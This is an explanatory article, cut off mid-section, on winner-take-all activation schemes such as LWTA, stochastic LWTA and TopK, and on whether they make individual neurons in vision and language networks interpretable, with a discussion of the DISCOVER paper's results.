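# Winner-take-all activations and the interpretability of single neurons

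## What makes a neuron interpretable, and why competition might help

In a winner-take-all layer of an artificial neural network, neurons compete and only the winners pass on a signal. The idea is modelled on the brain, where cells with similar functions sit in groups and inhibit one another, so that one cell's signal gets through and its neighbours fall silent. Engineers have studied artificial versions since the 1980s, and *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes that much of that work aimed at efficiency, such as using less memory. Some researchers now hope competition will make each neuron stand for one recognisable thing, so that a person or an automated tool can correctly describe what it detects.

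Training sets a network's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody chooses in advance what any one of them is for. The simplest way to understand the network would be to label each neuron with what it responds to, but this often fails in ordinary networks, especially language models.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight fixed in training and adds up the products. Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, a paper on competition in vision networks, write this as h = w·x, where x is the input, w is the list of weights, and h is the neuron's response. The response is large when the input matches the pattern in the weights and negative when the input opposes it. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1) has a response of 5 to the input (3, 1) and −3 to the input (0, 3).

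An activation function then turns the response into the neuron's activation, the number it passes on. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive responses unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so 5 stays 5 and −3 becomes 0. GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is common in language models and is similar to ReLU but has a smooth curve instead of a sharp corner. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a close approximation of GELU, h × sigmoid(1.7h), where h is the response and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response of 3 becomes about 2.98, 1 becomes about 0.85, and −1 becomes about −0.15. Under both functions, a neuron's activation depends only on its own response, whereas with competition it also depends on the responses of other neurons in the layer.

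In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the neurons sit in MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"). An MLP layer reads the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the layer's contribution as

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the residual stream, σ is the activation function, and b₁ and b₂ are constants fixed in training. The matrix W₁ widens x into a much longer list of responses, one per neuron, and W₂ narrows the activations back to the width of the stream. Each neuron therefore has two sides that an investigator can examine: the row of W₁ that determines which inputs activate it, and the column of W₂ that determines what it adds to the stream when it is active.

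### Why look at neurons at all

The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether those axes deserve more attention than other directions depends on the surrounding computation. If only matrix multiplications come before and after a set of activations, one can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix. The network then computes the same function with different axes, so the original axes were not special.

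An activation function blocks this manoeuvre. If two neurons have responses (0, −1), ReLU turns them into (0, 0). Rotating the responses by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (0.5, −0.5) instead. The rotation no longer cancels because the result of ReLU depends on the axes along which it is applied. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and *Toy Models* usually keeps the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. MLP layers have a privileged basis, but in principle the residual stream doesn't, because layers read it through matrices and add to it, and no elementwise function picks out its axes.

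In practice the contrast is less sharp. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that some transformers rescale each coordinate of the stream separately. It also notes that a privileged basis emerges in the stream anyway, which earlier work attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special the axes of hidden states are in 12 language models. They matched each axis of one model to the most similar axis of another and checked the match on held-out sentences, then did the same after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in every pair of models. So the axes aren't arbitrary, but such a small drop gives little reason to expect that they can be interpreted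 individually.

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means. It doesn't guarantee that the neuron means one thing.

### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues found a likely example in a single-layer language model. The neuron appears to activate on base64 text, which encodes binary data as strings of letters and digits. Consistent with this, when the neuron is active, it makes random-looking mixed-case strings more probable as the next piece of text and common English words less probable.

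A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in another small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No useful label covers all of these, and knowing that the neuron is active reveals little about the input. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition, requiring that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each of the concepts involved. Without that condition, incidental activation on a second kind of input would count as a second meaning.

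The definitions depend on the word "feature", which no one has defined satisfactorily. Elhage and colleagues provisionally define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. An observer may also mistake one unfamiliar concept for several. In a comment under the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Activity along it rises when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction has two meanings because he lacks the concept of entropy. Some judgments of polysemanticity may be mistakes of this kind, but Korean text and HTTP requests seem unlikely to share an underlying concept.

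The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation for why training would produce such neurons even if the activation function favours features that line up with the axes. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n, although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. Features that overlap a little interfere, since the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the others. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear together, so their features would rarely interfere.

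Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows why superposition implies polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions were neurons and one corner of the pentagon lay on the first axis, the next two corners would be at (0.31, 0.95) and (−0.81, 0.59). The second neuron would then have an activation of 0.95 for one feature and 0.59 for another. Rotating the pentagon doesn't help, because with five features and only two neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature.

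A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how a network could have fewer features than neurons, all perpendicular to one another, and still have polysemantic neurons because the features don't line up with the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as unproven. A design that prevents superposition will produce monosemantic neurons only if superposition was what made them polysemantic.

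Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and look for features afterwards. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a longer list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the feature strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. The SAE is a further network to train, however, and its reconstruction is only approximate, so its features may miss some of what the original model computes.

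### What competition is supposed to change

Competition instead changes the network itself, in the hope that its own neurons will be interpretable. It comes in several forms. Local winner-take-all (LWTA) divides a layer into small blocks of U units and lets one unit per block pass on its response, while the others output zero. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) doesn't force any unit to zero, but large responses in a layer shrink the small ones. TopK, or k-winner-take-all, keeps the k largest activations across a layer and sets the rest to zero.

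The case for these designs rests on several independent claims. The most modest is that if few neurons are active on an input, someone who wants to know how the network handled that input has few neurons to examine. Panousis and Chatzis make this argument for LWTA, where the saving follows from the design because a layer of 3,072 units in blocks of four has 768 winners on every input. An ordinary ReLU layer also outputs a zero for each negative response, so the real saving depends on how many neurons would be active in a comparable layer without competition. A short list of active neurons also helps only if their descriptions are accurate, which having fewer active neurons does not guarantee.

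A more ambitious claim is that winners specialise. A unit that wins only on certain inputs contributes to the output only on those inputs. In the simplest version of LWTA, where the largest response always wins, training on an input changes only the winner's weights within each block. The argument is that, over time, different units in a block will come to win on different kinds of input.

Such a division is plausible, but a person might not recognise the parts. In LWTA one unit has to win in every block on every input, so in a block of two each unit wins half the time on average. A unit that detected lamps would be active on fewer than half of all photographs. A unit can also win with a weak or negative response if its rivals' responses are lower. An investigator who knows that a unit won therefore knows how it compared with its neighbours, but any specific meaning would have to lie in the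 size of its activation. Larger blocks make winning rarer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The argument most relevant to superposition is that competition weakens features spread over many neurons. A block of four units could represent a feature as (2, 0, 0, 0), all on one unit, or as (1, 1, 1, 1), shared equally. The two vectors have the same length, but if only one unit can pass on its response, the first is unchanged and the second loses half its length. SoLU has a similar but softer effect. Training should therefore favour networks that put each feature on its own neuron.

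The strength of this pressure depends on the design. In LWTA, units compete only within a block, so a feature that uses one unit in each of a hundred blocks can win in all of them, and features can still be spread across the layer. TopK makes neurons compete across the whole layer, but it allows any combination of up to k neurons. Packing in more features can also improve a network's predictions, which works against the pressure to line features up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary activation function already creates some of this pressure, and that a large enough gain from packing will outweigh it. Competition increases the pressure but doesn't reduce the gain from packing.

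In a related study of ordinary networks, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) proposed that neurons that are active while others are silent are more interpretable. They reasoned from the geometry of ReLU. Two neurons divide the plane of possible responses into four quadrants. ReLU leaves the quadrant where both responses are positive unchanged and sends the one where both are negative to zero. In each of the other two, only one neuron stays active, and it alone has to represent all the inputs that fall there. They suggested that if many inputs fall in such a quadrant, its neuron will tend to have a meaning of its own.

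In an image classifier, neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer scored lower on a measure of interpretability. This is a correlation in a network with no built-in competition, so it doesn't show whether forcing a neuron to be active alone would make it interpretable. The geometry could even suggest the opposite, since the only neuron active in a crowded quadrant may have more things to represent.

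### Sparse, coherent at the top, or monosemantic

Studies in this literature use "interpretable" to describe different findings: that few neurons are active on each input, that the inputs which activate a neuron most strongly look alike, or that a neuron is monosemantic over its whole range, including weak activations. Only the third is the kind of interpretability that competition is hoped to produce.

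A neuron can easily be sparse without being monosemantic, or the reverse. A neuron that is active on only one input in a thousand could still respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests. A neuron that tracked the overall brightness of an image would have a single meaning but be active on nearly every image.

It is easier to mistake strong activations for the whole range, because people usually look at the strong ones. It is quick to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and search them for a common theme. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies neurons from the 50 samples with the highest activation, and presents one neuron as monosemantic because it activates strongly only on parts of images that show lamps. The neuron might respond more weakly to other things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides each neuron's activations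 into eight equal bands, from zero to the maximum, and sorts the images in each band by subject. One neuron has snow-related images at the top and dogs lower down. A label based on its strongest activations would be "snow" and would miss the dogs, even though the upper bands hold far fewer images than the lower ones. Foote (2024) writes in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* that a complete picture of a neuron in a language model requires examples from further down the range, which often reveal a wider variety of behaviour.

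A neuron with several meanings can sometimes still be interpreted. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) plots the activations of single neurons for each concept and finds roughly bell-shaped distributions. In some polysemantic neurons, these distributions are partly separate, so the size of the activation gives a clue to which concept is present. The size gives no clue when the distributions overlap completely, as they do in other neurons.

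Judging neurons by their strongest activations can be especially misleading in experiments on competition. Elhage and colleagues used this method, hoping that a neuron which looks monosemantic when strongly active would usually be monosemantic in general. They later added a caveat to their paper that further experiments had made them less optimistic, at least when researchers optimise a network so that its large activations are monosemantic. Competition changes the sizes of activations, so if it enlarges a neuron's activation for one feature and shrinks it for the others, the strongest examples will seem to show a single feature even if the neuron still responds to the others.

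## How a winner-take-all block works

Local winner-take-all (LWTA) has the bluntest effect on activations of the designs that make neurons compete, because it sets all but one unit in each block to zero. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that later work builds on.

### The largest response wins

Each unit in a block has its own weights and computes its response, h, as any other neuron does. The activation of unit u is then

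y_u = h_u if h_u ≥ h_v for every other unit v in the block, and y_u = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has two blocks, A and B, with four units each. In block A the responses are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 0.1), so the block outputs (2.0, 0, 0, 0). In block B they are (−0.3, −1.2, −0.7, −2.0), so the block outputs (−0.3, 0, 0, 0). All four responses in B are negative because the input opposes the units' weights, but the unit with the least negative response still wins. If two units tie, the first one in the block wins. A block outputs all zeros only if the winning response is exactly zero.

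LWTA needs no other activation function. As long as the winners stay the same, the network only multiplies by matrices, so all of its nonlinearity comes from the winners changing between inputs. Srivastava and colleagues cite proofs by Wolfgang Maass that networks with winner-take-all as their only nonlinearity can compute as much as networks of threshold or sigmoid units. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, an LWTA network with three layers of 500 two-unit blocks misclassified 1.28% of the test images, while the comparable published figure for ReLU was 1.43%.

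In many of the brain regions that inspired the idea, cells excite their close neighbours and inhibit cells over a wider area. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) describes a minimal circuit of this kind, in which any number of excitatory neurons each excite themselves and one shared inhibitory neuron. The inhibitory neuron suppresses them all, and under suitable conditions only the excitatory neuron with the strongest input stays active. An artificial LWTA block takes the maximum directly, without simulating these dynamics.

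Only the winners learn from an input. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. A slight change to a losing unit's weights leaves its output at zero, so their gradients are zero. A losing unit can still become active later, because training may lower the winner's response below its own. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that an LWTA network may therefore use more of its capacity than a ReLU network, in which a neuron that is never active never learns.

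These gradients show how the winner's activation should change, but not whether another unit should have won. A small change in the weights usually leaves the winner the same, and when the winner does change, the output jumps. The problem is worse if units can output only 0 or 1, as in spiking networks, which imitate the all-or-nothing pulses of brain cells. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), the winner outputs 1 regardless of the size of its response, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use a substitute.

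### The same responses under ReLU and maxout

ReLU and maxout, another activation function from the same period, treat the two example blocks differently.

| Rule | Block A: (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 0.1) | Block B: (−0.3, −1.2, −0.7, −2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| LWTA | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| ReLU | (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Maxout | 2.0 | −0.3 |

Under ReLU, three neurons in A are active and none in B are. A ReLU neuron is active only if the input matches its weights at least a little, whereas an LWTA unit may be active only because the input matches its weights less badly than those of the other units in its block.

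LWTA isn't necessarily sparser than ReLU. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two rules for every combination of signs in a pair of units and found that each unit passes on its response in half the cases under both. ReLU sometimes passes on both responses and sometimes neither, while LWTA always passes on exactly one. If positive and negative responses are equally common, a layer with blocks of two has as many active units as a ReLU layer of the same width, and only larger blocks make it sparser.

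*Maxout Networks* (2013) introduced maxout, which outputs only the largest response in each group. The next layer receives 2.0 from group A and −0.3 from group B, with no indication of which units produced them. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues describe a maxout block as an LWTA block whose units share their outgoing weights. In an ordinary LWTA block, each unit has its own outgoing weights, so a 2.0 from one unit can affect the next layer quite differently from a 2.0 from its neighbour.

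This difference matters for labeling units. An LWTA unit, like a neuron in an MLP layer, has both an input side and an output side to examine. The units in a maxout block differ only on the input side, because later layers receive the winning value but not which unit produced it.

### Drawing the winner at random

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition* (2018), Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis introduced stochastic LWTA, which replaces the fixed rule with a random choice of winner that favors larger responses. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues give a biological reason for the randomness: the same stimulus can produce different patterns of activity in the same brain circuit on different occasions.

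The odds come from the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one:

p_u = exp(h_u) / Σ_v exp(h_v)

The sum runs over the units in the block. A categorical draw (a single random choice with these probabilities) then selects one winning unit, which passes on its response unchanged. In block A, the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.11. The first unit usually wins, but in roughly one pass out of 29 the second unit wins and the block outputs −1.0. In block B, where no unit matches the input, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.08. The first unit is still the most likely to win, but the draw is much closer to uniform than in block A.

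A block that matches the input poorly can still have a likely winner. The softmax depends only on the differences between responses, so subtracting 5 from every response in A, which gives (−3.0, −6.0, −4.5, −4.9), leaves the odds unchanged. The resulting block matches the input worse than B does, but its first unit still wins 70% of the time. High odds of winning are therefore no evidence that the input contains what the unit detects.

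The lottery makes training harder, because there is no gradient through a random choice of one unit. Panousis and colleagues use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which builds on another way of making the same draw. One takes the logarithm of each unit's probability, adds random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and picks the unit with the largest total. Each unit then wins with exactly its softmax probability. For training, a second softmax replaces the final pick and gives each unit a share of the win:

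s_u = exp((log p_u + g_u)/τ) / Σ_v exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ)

Here g_u is the noise for unit u, and τ is a setting called the temperature. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) shows that as the temperature approaches zero, these shares approach a true draw, with one unit at 1 and the others at 0. At very high temperatures the shares become equal. The shares change smoothly with the weights at any temperature above zero, so training can use their gradients.

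For example, suppose the noise for block A is (−0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3). At a temperature of 0.67, the value in the 2021 experiments, the shares are about 0.56, 0.02, 0.36 and 0.07. Each unit outputs its response multiplied by its share, so the third unit contributes 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 even though the first has the largest share. At a temperature of 0.1, the first unit's share would be 0.95 and the third's 0.05. Losing units therefore both pass on some signal and learn from the input during training. The argument that units specialise because only winners learn is thus only approximate for this rule, though it applies fully to the 2013 rule.

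The training objective also includes a penalty for odds that differ from equality. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, give it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unit's odds and 1/U, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For one block it equals

Σ_u p_u log(U × p_u)

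The penalty is zero if all units have the same odds. It is 0.49 for block A and 0.15 for block B, and it would be log 4, or 1.39, for a block of four with a certain winner. Since the odds depend on the input, the penalty discourages decisive wins on each input separately. A perfectly balanced block in which each unit won with certainty on its own quarter of the inputs would still incur the full 1.39 on every input. Sharp specialisation will therefore develop only to the extent that it improves the network's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

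After training, the 2018 version stops drawing the winner at random and uses the unit with the highest probability of winning. The 2021 versions keep the random draws, and one of them averages the network's predictions over five sets of draws. Random draws make units harder to label, because the same image may activate a unit on one pass and not on the next. The first unit in block A would be inactive on 30% of passes even if the input stayed the same. A single recording of which units were active would therefore be unreliable, but an investigator can average over many passes or study the unit's probability of winning.

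Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in an image, which produces a feature map, a grid of responses showing where a pattern occurs. In the 2018 version, whole maps compete and one map per block survives. In the later of the two 2021 papers, the maps compete separately at each position, so one map can win in the sky and another on the grass below.

### A winner on every input

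A ReLU neuron can stay silent on everything except the few inputs it detects. An LWTA unit can do this only if its neighbours win on all the others. How much this limits the units is a matter of simple arithmetic, which follows from the rule itself and not from any experiment. Let r_u be the fraction of inputs on which unit u wins, or its average probability of winning if the draw is random. Each input has one winner per block, so

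r_1 + r_2 + … + r_U = 1.

Suppose the images fall into 1,000 equally common classes, and each unit in a block of 16 detects a different one. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so the 16 detected classes make up 1.6%. Some unit must still win on the other 98.4%. If the units share those wins equally, each wins on 6.25% of all images. Only about one in 62 of a unit's wins is then on the class it detects, so knowing that it won would reveal almost nothing about the image.

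One unit could take all the surplus wins. It would then win on 98.5% of images, with no better label than "everything else", and the other 15 would be clean detectors sharing the remaining 1.5%. Stochastic LWTA discourages this arrangement because a near-certain winner in a block of 16 incurs a penalty of almost log 16, or 2.77, on every input.

The rule doesn't require the winner's activation to be close to zero when nothing matches. Under the deterministic rule, the block with responses (−3.0, −6.0, −4.5, −4.9) passes on −3.0, which is larger in absolute value than the 2.0 from a good match in block A. Training might make the winner's activation close to zero in such cases, and the forced win would then have little effect on the next layer, so an investigator could ignore it.

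A block could also divide the inputs into broad categories that cover every input, such as 16 ranges of brightness. This suits LWTA best, because exactly one category always applies. But the units in a block each win on 1/U of inputs on average, and many features worth naming are much rarer than that. For example, Korean text might make up a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. A unit could win on exactly the Korean inputs only if the other units in its block won more often than average.

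### What the winners reveal about classes

The winners depend on what an image shows. Srivastava and colleagues tested this in their 2013 paper with a trained LWTA network and 10,000 images of digits. For each digit, they listed the units that were active on at least 90% of its images, then compared the lists. Similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 shared more units than 1 and 2 did. The lists for different digits overlapped much less after training than before it, so training had divided up the layer to some extent, but many units were still on more than one list.

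A second experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence of the same division. Neural networks tend to forget one task when they learn another, because the new training overwrites the old weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, restored the output weights from the first stage, and tested the networks on 0 to 4 again. Error rose from 1.55% to 6.12% for the LWTA network, from 1.30% to 16.63% for the ReLU network, and from 1.38% to 57.84% for a network with sigmoid units. These are averages over ten runs that varied widely, and with other training settings the advantage over ReLU was usually about a factor of two. The result fits the idea that training on the second set of digits mostly changed units that the first set didn't depend on. Those units needn't be divided by individual digit, since a unit that helped with all of 0 to 4 would survive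 just as well as one that helped with a single digit.

The 2014 paper *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* describes each image by a string of ones and zeros that records which units in the last hidden layer were active, ignoring the sizes of their activations. When Srivastava and colleagues plotted the strings for the 10,000 MNIST test images so that similar strings lay close together, they saw ten clusters, one for each digit. The same layer of an untrained network showed no such structure. Some images lay in the wrong cluster, such as 4s among the 9s, and the network tended to misclassify them in the same way. The patterns formed early in training. In one reported training run, a typical unit at first switched between active and inactive on about 20% of images from one pass through the training data to the next, and this fell below 5% after about three passes.

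They then measured how much information the strings contain by classifying each test image according to the training images with the most similar strings. The LWTA network's strings gave 154 errors in 10,000, almost as few as the 142 from the network's own output layer, so knowing which units won was nearly enough to recognise a digit.

This result didn't require competition between units. With a ReLU network, the strings gave 158 errors and the output layer gave 161. With a maxout network, the figures were 131 and 116. Srivastava and colleagues also count ReLU as a competitive function because each response competes with zero, but any ordinary ReLU network has this kind of competition.

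The strings lost more information on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, strings from maxout networks gave an error of 11.4%, while the same method applied to full activations gave 9.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the errors were 43.6% and 37.5%. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the reported error is the share of images whose correct class was not among the five best guesses. This error was 13.5% for one large convolutional network and 20.4% for the strings from that network.

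All these results concern the pattern of winners across a layer, and a pattern can identify a class even if no single unit does. Two blocks of two units have four possible pairs of winners, so each of four classes could have its own pair, but every unit would then win for two classes. A layer with hundreds of blocks allows far more such codes. Srivastava and colleagues' classifier compares whole strings, so it would perform equally well whether each digit had its own units or the digits shared all the units.

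Panousis and colleagues compared winners more directly in their 2018 paper. In a stochastic LWTA network trained on MNIST, with two units per block, they found which unit in each block won most often for each digit. Any two digits had the same most frequent winner in fewer than half of the blocks, which they took as strong evidence that the winners encode what distinguishes the digits.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each block has only two units and winners assigned by coin toss would agree in about half of the blocks. A low overlap is also evidence against units that stand for a single digit. If one unit wins for five digits and its neighbour for the other five, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of digits share a winner (44%), which is the lowest possible share. If one unit wins for a single digit and its neighbour for the other nine, 36 pairs share a winner (80%). The average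 in this network was below 50%, so the typical block must have split the digits roughly evenly, with most units being the usual winner for about half of them.

Larger blocks could allow narrower units, but the first attempt went badly. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, a small network with blocks of four reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for the same network with blocks of two. In the layer that the paper examines, each unit had an average probability of about 25% of winning for every class. Units may still have won confidently on individual images, but knowing which unit won a block did not help identify the class. Panousis and colleagues suspect that the layer was too small, since only 4 of its 16 units could be active at once. Later results with larger networks support this explanation, because moving from two units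 per block to four lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Early uses of stochastic LWTA

Panousis and colleagues first used stochastic LWTA to make networks smaller, and added a second mechanism that learns which connections the network doesn't need. On MNIST, a network with blocks of two kept about 19,000 of its roughly 266,000 weights and had an error of 1.7%, compared with 1.6% for the original network. With all its connections, it had an error of 1.31%, compared with 1.60% for a ReLU version trained in the same way, so competition didn't reduce accuracy on this easy task.

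The 2021 papers examined adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. A common method, projected gradient descent, uses the network's gradients to find harmful changes in many small steps. Under this attack, a ReLU network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.2% to 8.2%. A deterministic LWTA network had 30.2% accuracy and a stochastic one had 90.0%, so most of the gain came from the random draw rather than from competition. Adding the mechanism that removes connections raised the stochastic network's accuracy to 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 7.0% with ReLU and 80.4% with stochastic LWTA.

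*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* extended the test to larger networks whose training included attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks had 92.3% accuracy on unmodified images and 82.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. The best earlier method in the comparison had 65.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

A randomised network can seem robust merely because its gradients mislead the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that this is often the main reason randomised defences appear to work, and that such networks remain vulnerable to better attacks. They also show that a common checklist for detecting the problem can miss it.

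A related defence had already failed in this way. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed keeping only the k largest activations in a layer to hinder gradient-based attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), other researchers showed that the defence was vulnerable to an attack that took more steps and estimated the gradient by averaging.

Panousis and colleagues tested stochastic LWTA against attacks that average the gradient over 20 random draws, and their best network's accuracy fell only to 79.0% in the worst case they report. This makes misleading gradients a less likely explanation for the robustness but doesn't rule it out, particularly since they attribute the robustness to randomness that keeps attackers from exploiting the gradients. Either explanation concerns how hard the network is to fool, and the units could be polysemantic in both cases.

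*Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (2022), by Panousis, Antoniadis and Chatzis, brought the work closer to interpretability. It aimed to make the units of a network represent different things. It combines stochastic LWTA with an existing training method that splits a network's internal representation into two parts and discourages them from carrying the same information.

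Using LWTA instead of ReLU hardly changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, five runs with blocks of two had an average error of 6.07% and a best of 6.01%, compared with 6.10% for the same method with ReLU. Picking the largest response instead of drawing the winner gave an error of 6.27%. A simple linear classifier that predicted the classes from the network's internal representation was 93.4% accurate with LWTA and 92.9% with ReLU. On the output of the last convolutional layer, its accuracy was 32.2% with LWTA and 31.2% with ReLU.

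The difference was much clearer in pictures of the feature maps. Two maps from the ReLU network overlapped considerably, while two competing LWTA maps never did. LWTA maps in the same block can't overlap, even in a network with random weights, because only one of them can be active at each position. Panousis and colleagues concede that the ReLU maps are more "aesthetically pleasing", and they didn't test whether a person could tell what any of the maps detected.

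## DISCOVER: winner-take-all vision networks matched to text descriptions

LWTA experiments up to 2022 compared patterns of winners but did not label individual units. Panousis and Chatzis tried to label them in *DISCOVER*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They trained image classifiers with stochastic LWTA in place of the usual activation functions, then used an automated tool to match each unit to a word or short phrase. Their results better support the claim that competition leaves few units to examine than the claim that it makes units easier to describe.

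### The networks and their accuracy

Two of the networks were DeiT vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches, and the final layer predicts the image's class from it. DeiT-Tiny has 12 layers, vectors of 192 numbers and about 5 million parameters, according to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). DeiT-Small has vectors twice as long and about 22 million parameters. Panousis and Chatzis trained both on ImageNet. They trained the third network, a convolutional network called ResNet-18, on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

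In the transformers, LWTA replaced GELU in the MLP layers. The number of units stayed the same, so the 768 neurons in each MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny became 384 blocks of two, 96 blocks of eight, 48 blocks of 16 or 32 blocks of 24. In the ResNet, feature maps competed separately at each position.

Panousis and Chatzis trained the networks with a "straight-through" variant of Gumbel-Softmax, in which only the winner passes on its response and the smooth shares are used only to compute gradients. The trained networks still draw winners at random, and each prediction is an average over four draws.

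| Network | Units per block | Accuracy | Units active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | dense baseline | 72.2% | varies |
| DeiT-Tiny | 2 | 72.5% | 50% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 8 | 71.7% | 12.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 16 | 71.1% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 24 | 70.5% | 4.2% |
| DeiT-Small | dense baseline | 77.0% | varies |
| DeiT-Small | 2 | 77.3% | 50% |
| DeiT-Small | 12 | 77.0% | 8.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 16 | 76.7% | 6.25% |
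| ResNet-18 | dense baseline | 52.25% | varies |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 53.9% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 51.0% | 25% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 49.5% | 12.5% |

Blocks of two gave slightly better accuracy than the dense baseline in all three networks. Larger blocks lowered accuracy, though surprisingly little in the transformers. DeiT-Tiny lost 1.1 points with blocks of 16 and 1.7 points with blocks of 24, while the ResNet lost 2.75 points with blocks of only eight.

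The LWTA and dense transformers differed in their image processing as well as their activation function. The standard recipe for DeiT alters the training images heavily, using steps such as MixUp, which blends two photographs into one, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another. Panousis and Chatzis turned these steps off for the LWTA networks because they lowered accuracy, but found that dense networks do worse without them. Giving each network the recipe that suits it is fair when comparing accuracy but less fair when comparing neurons, because training on blended photographs might itself make neurons harder to describe. The two kinds of ResNet had the same image processing, but all the comparisons of descriptions in the paper involve transformers.

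### How a neuron gets its description

Automatic naming of this kind goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. Their method needs images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears, and they assembled a dataset called Broden for the purpose. The method finds the places where a unit's activation is among its highest 0.5% and compares them with the marked regions for each concept. The measure is intersection over union:

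IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

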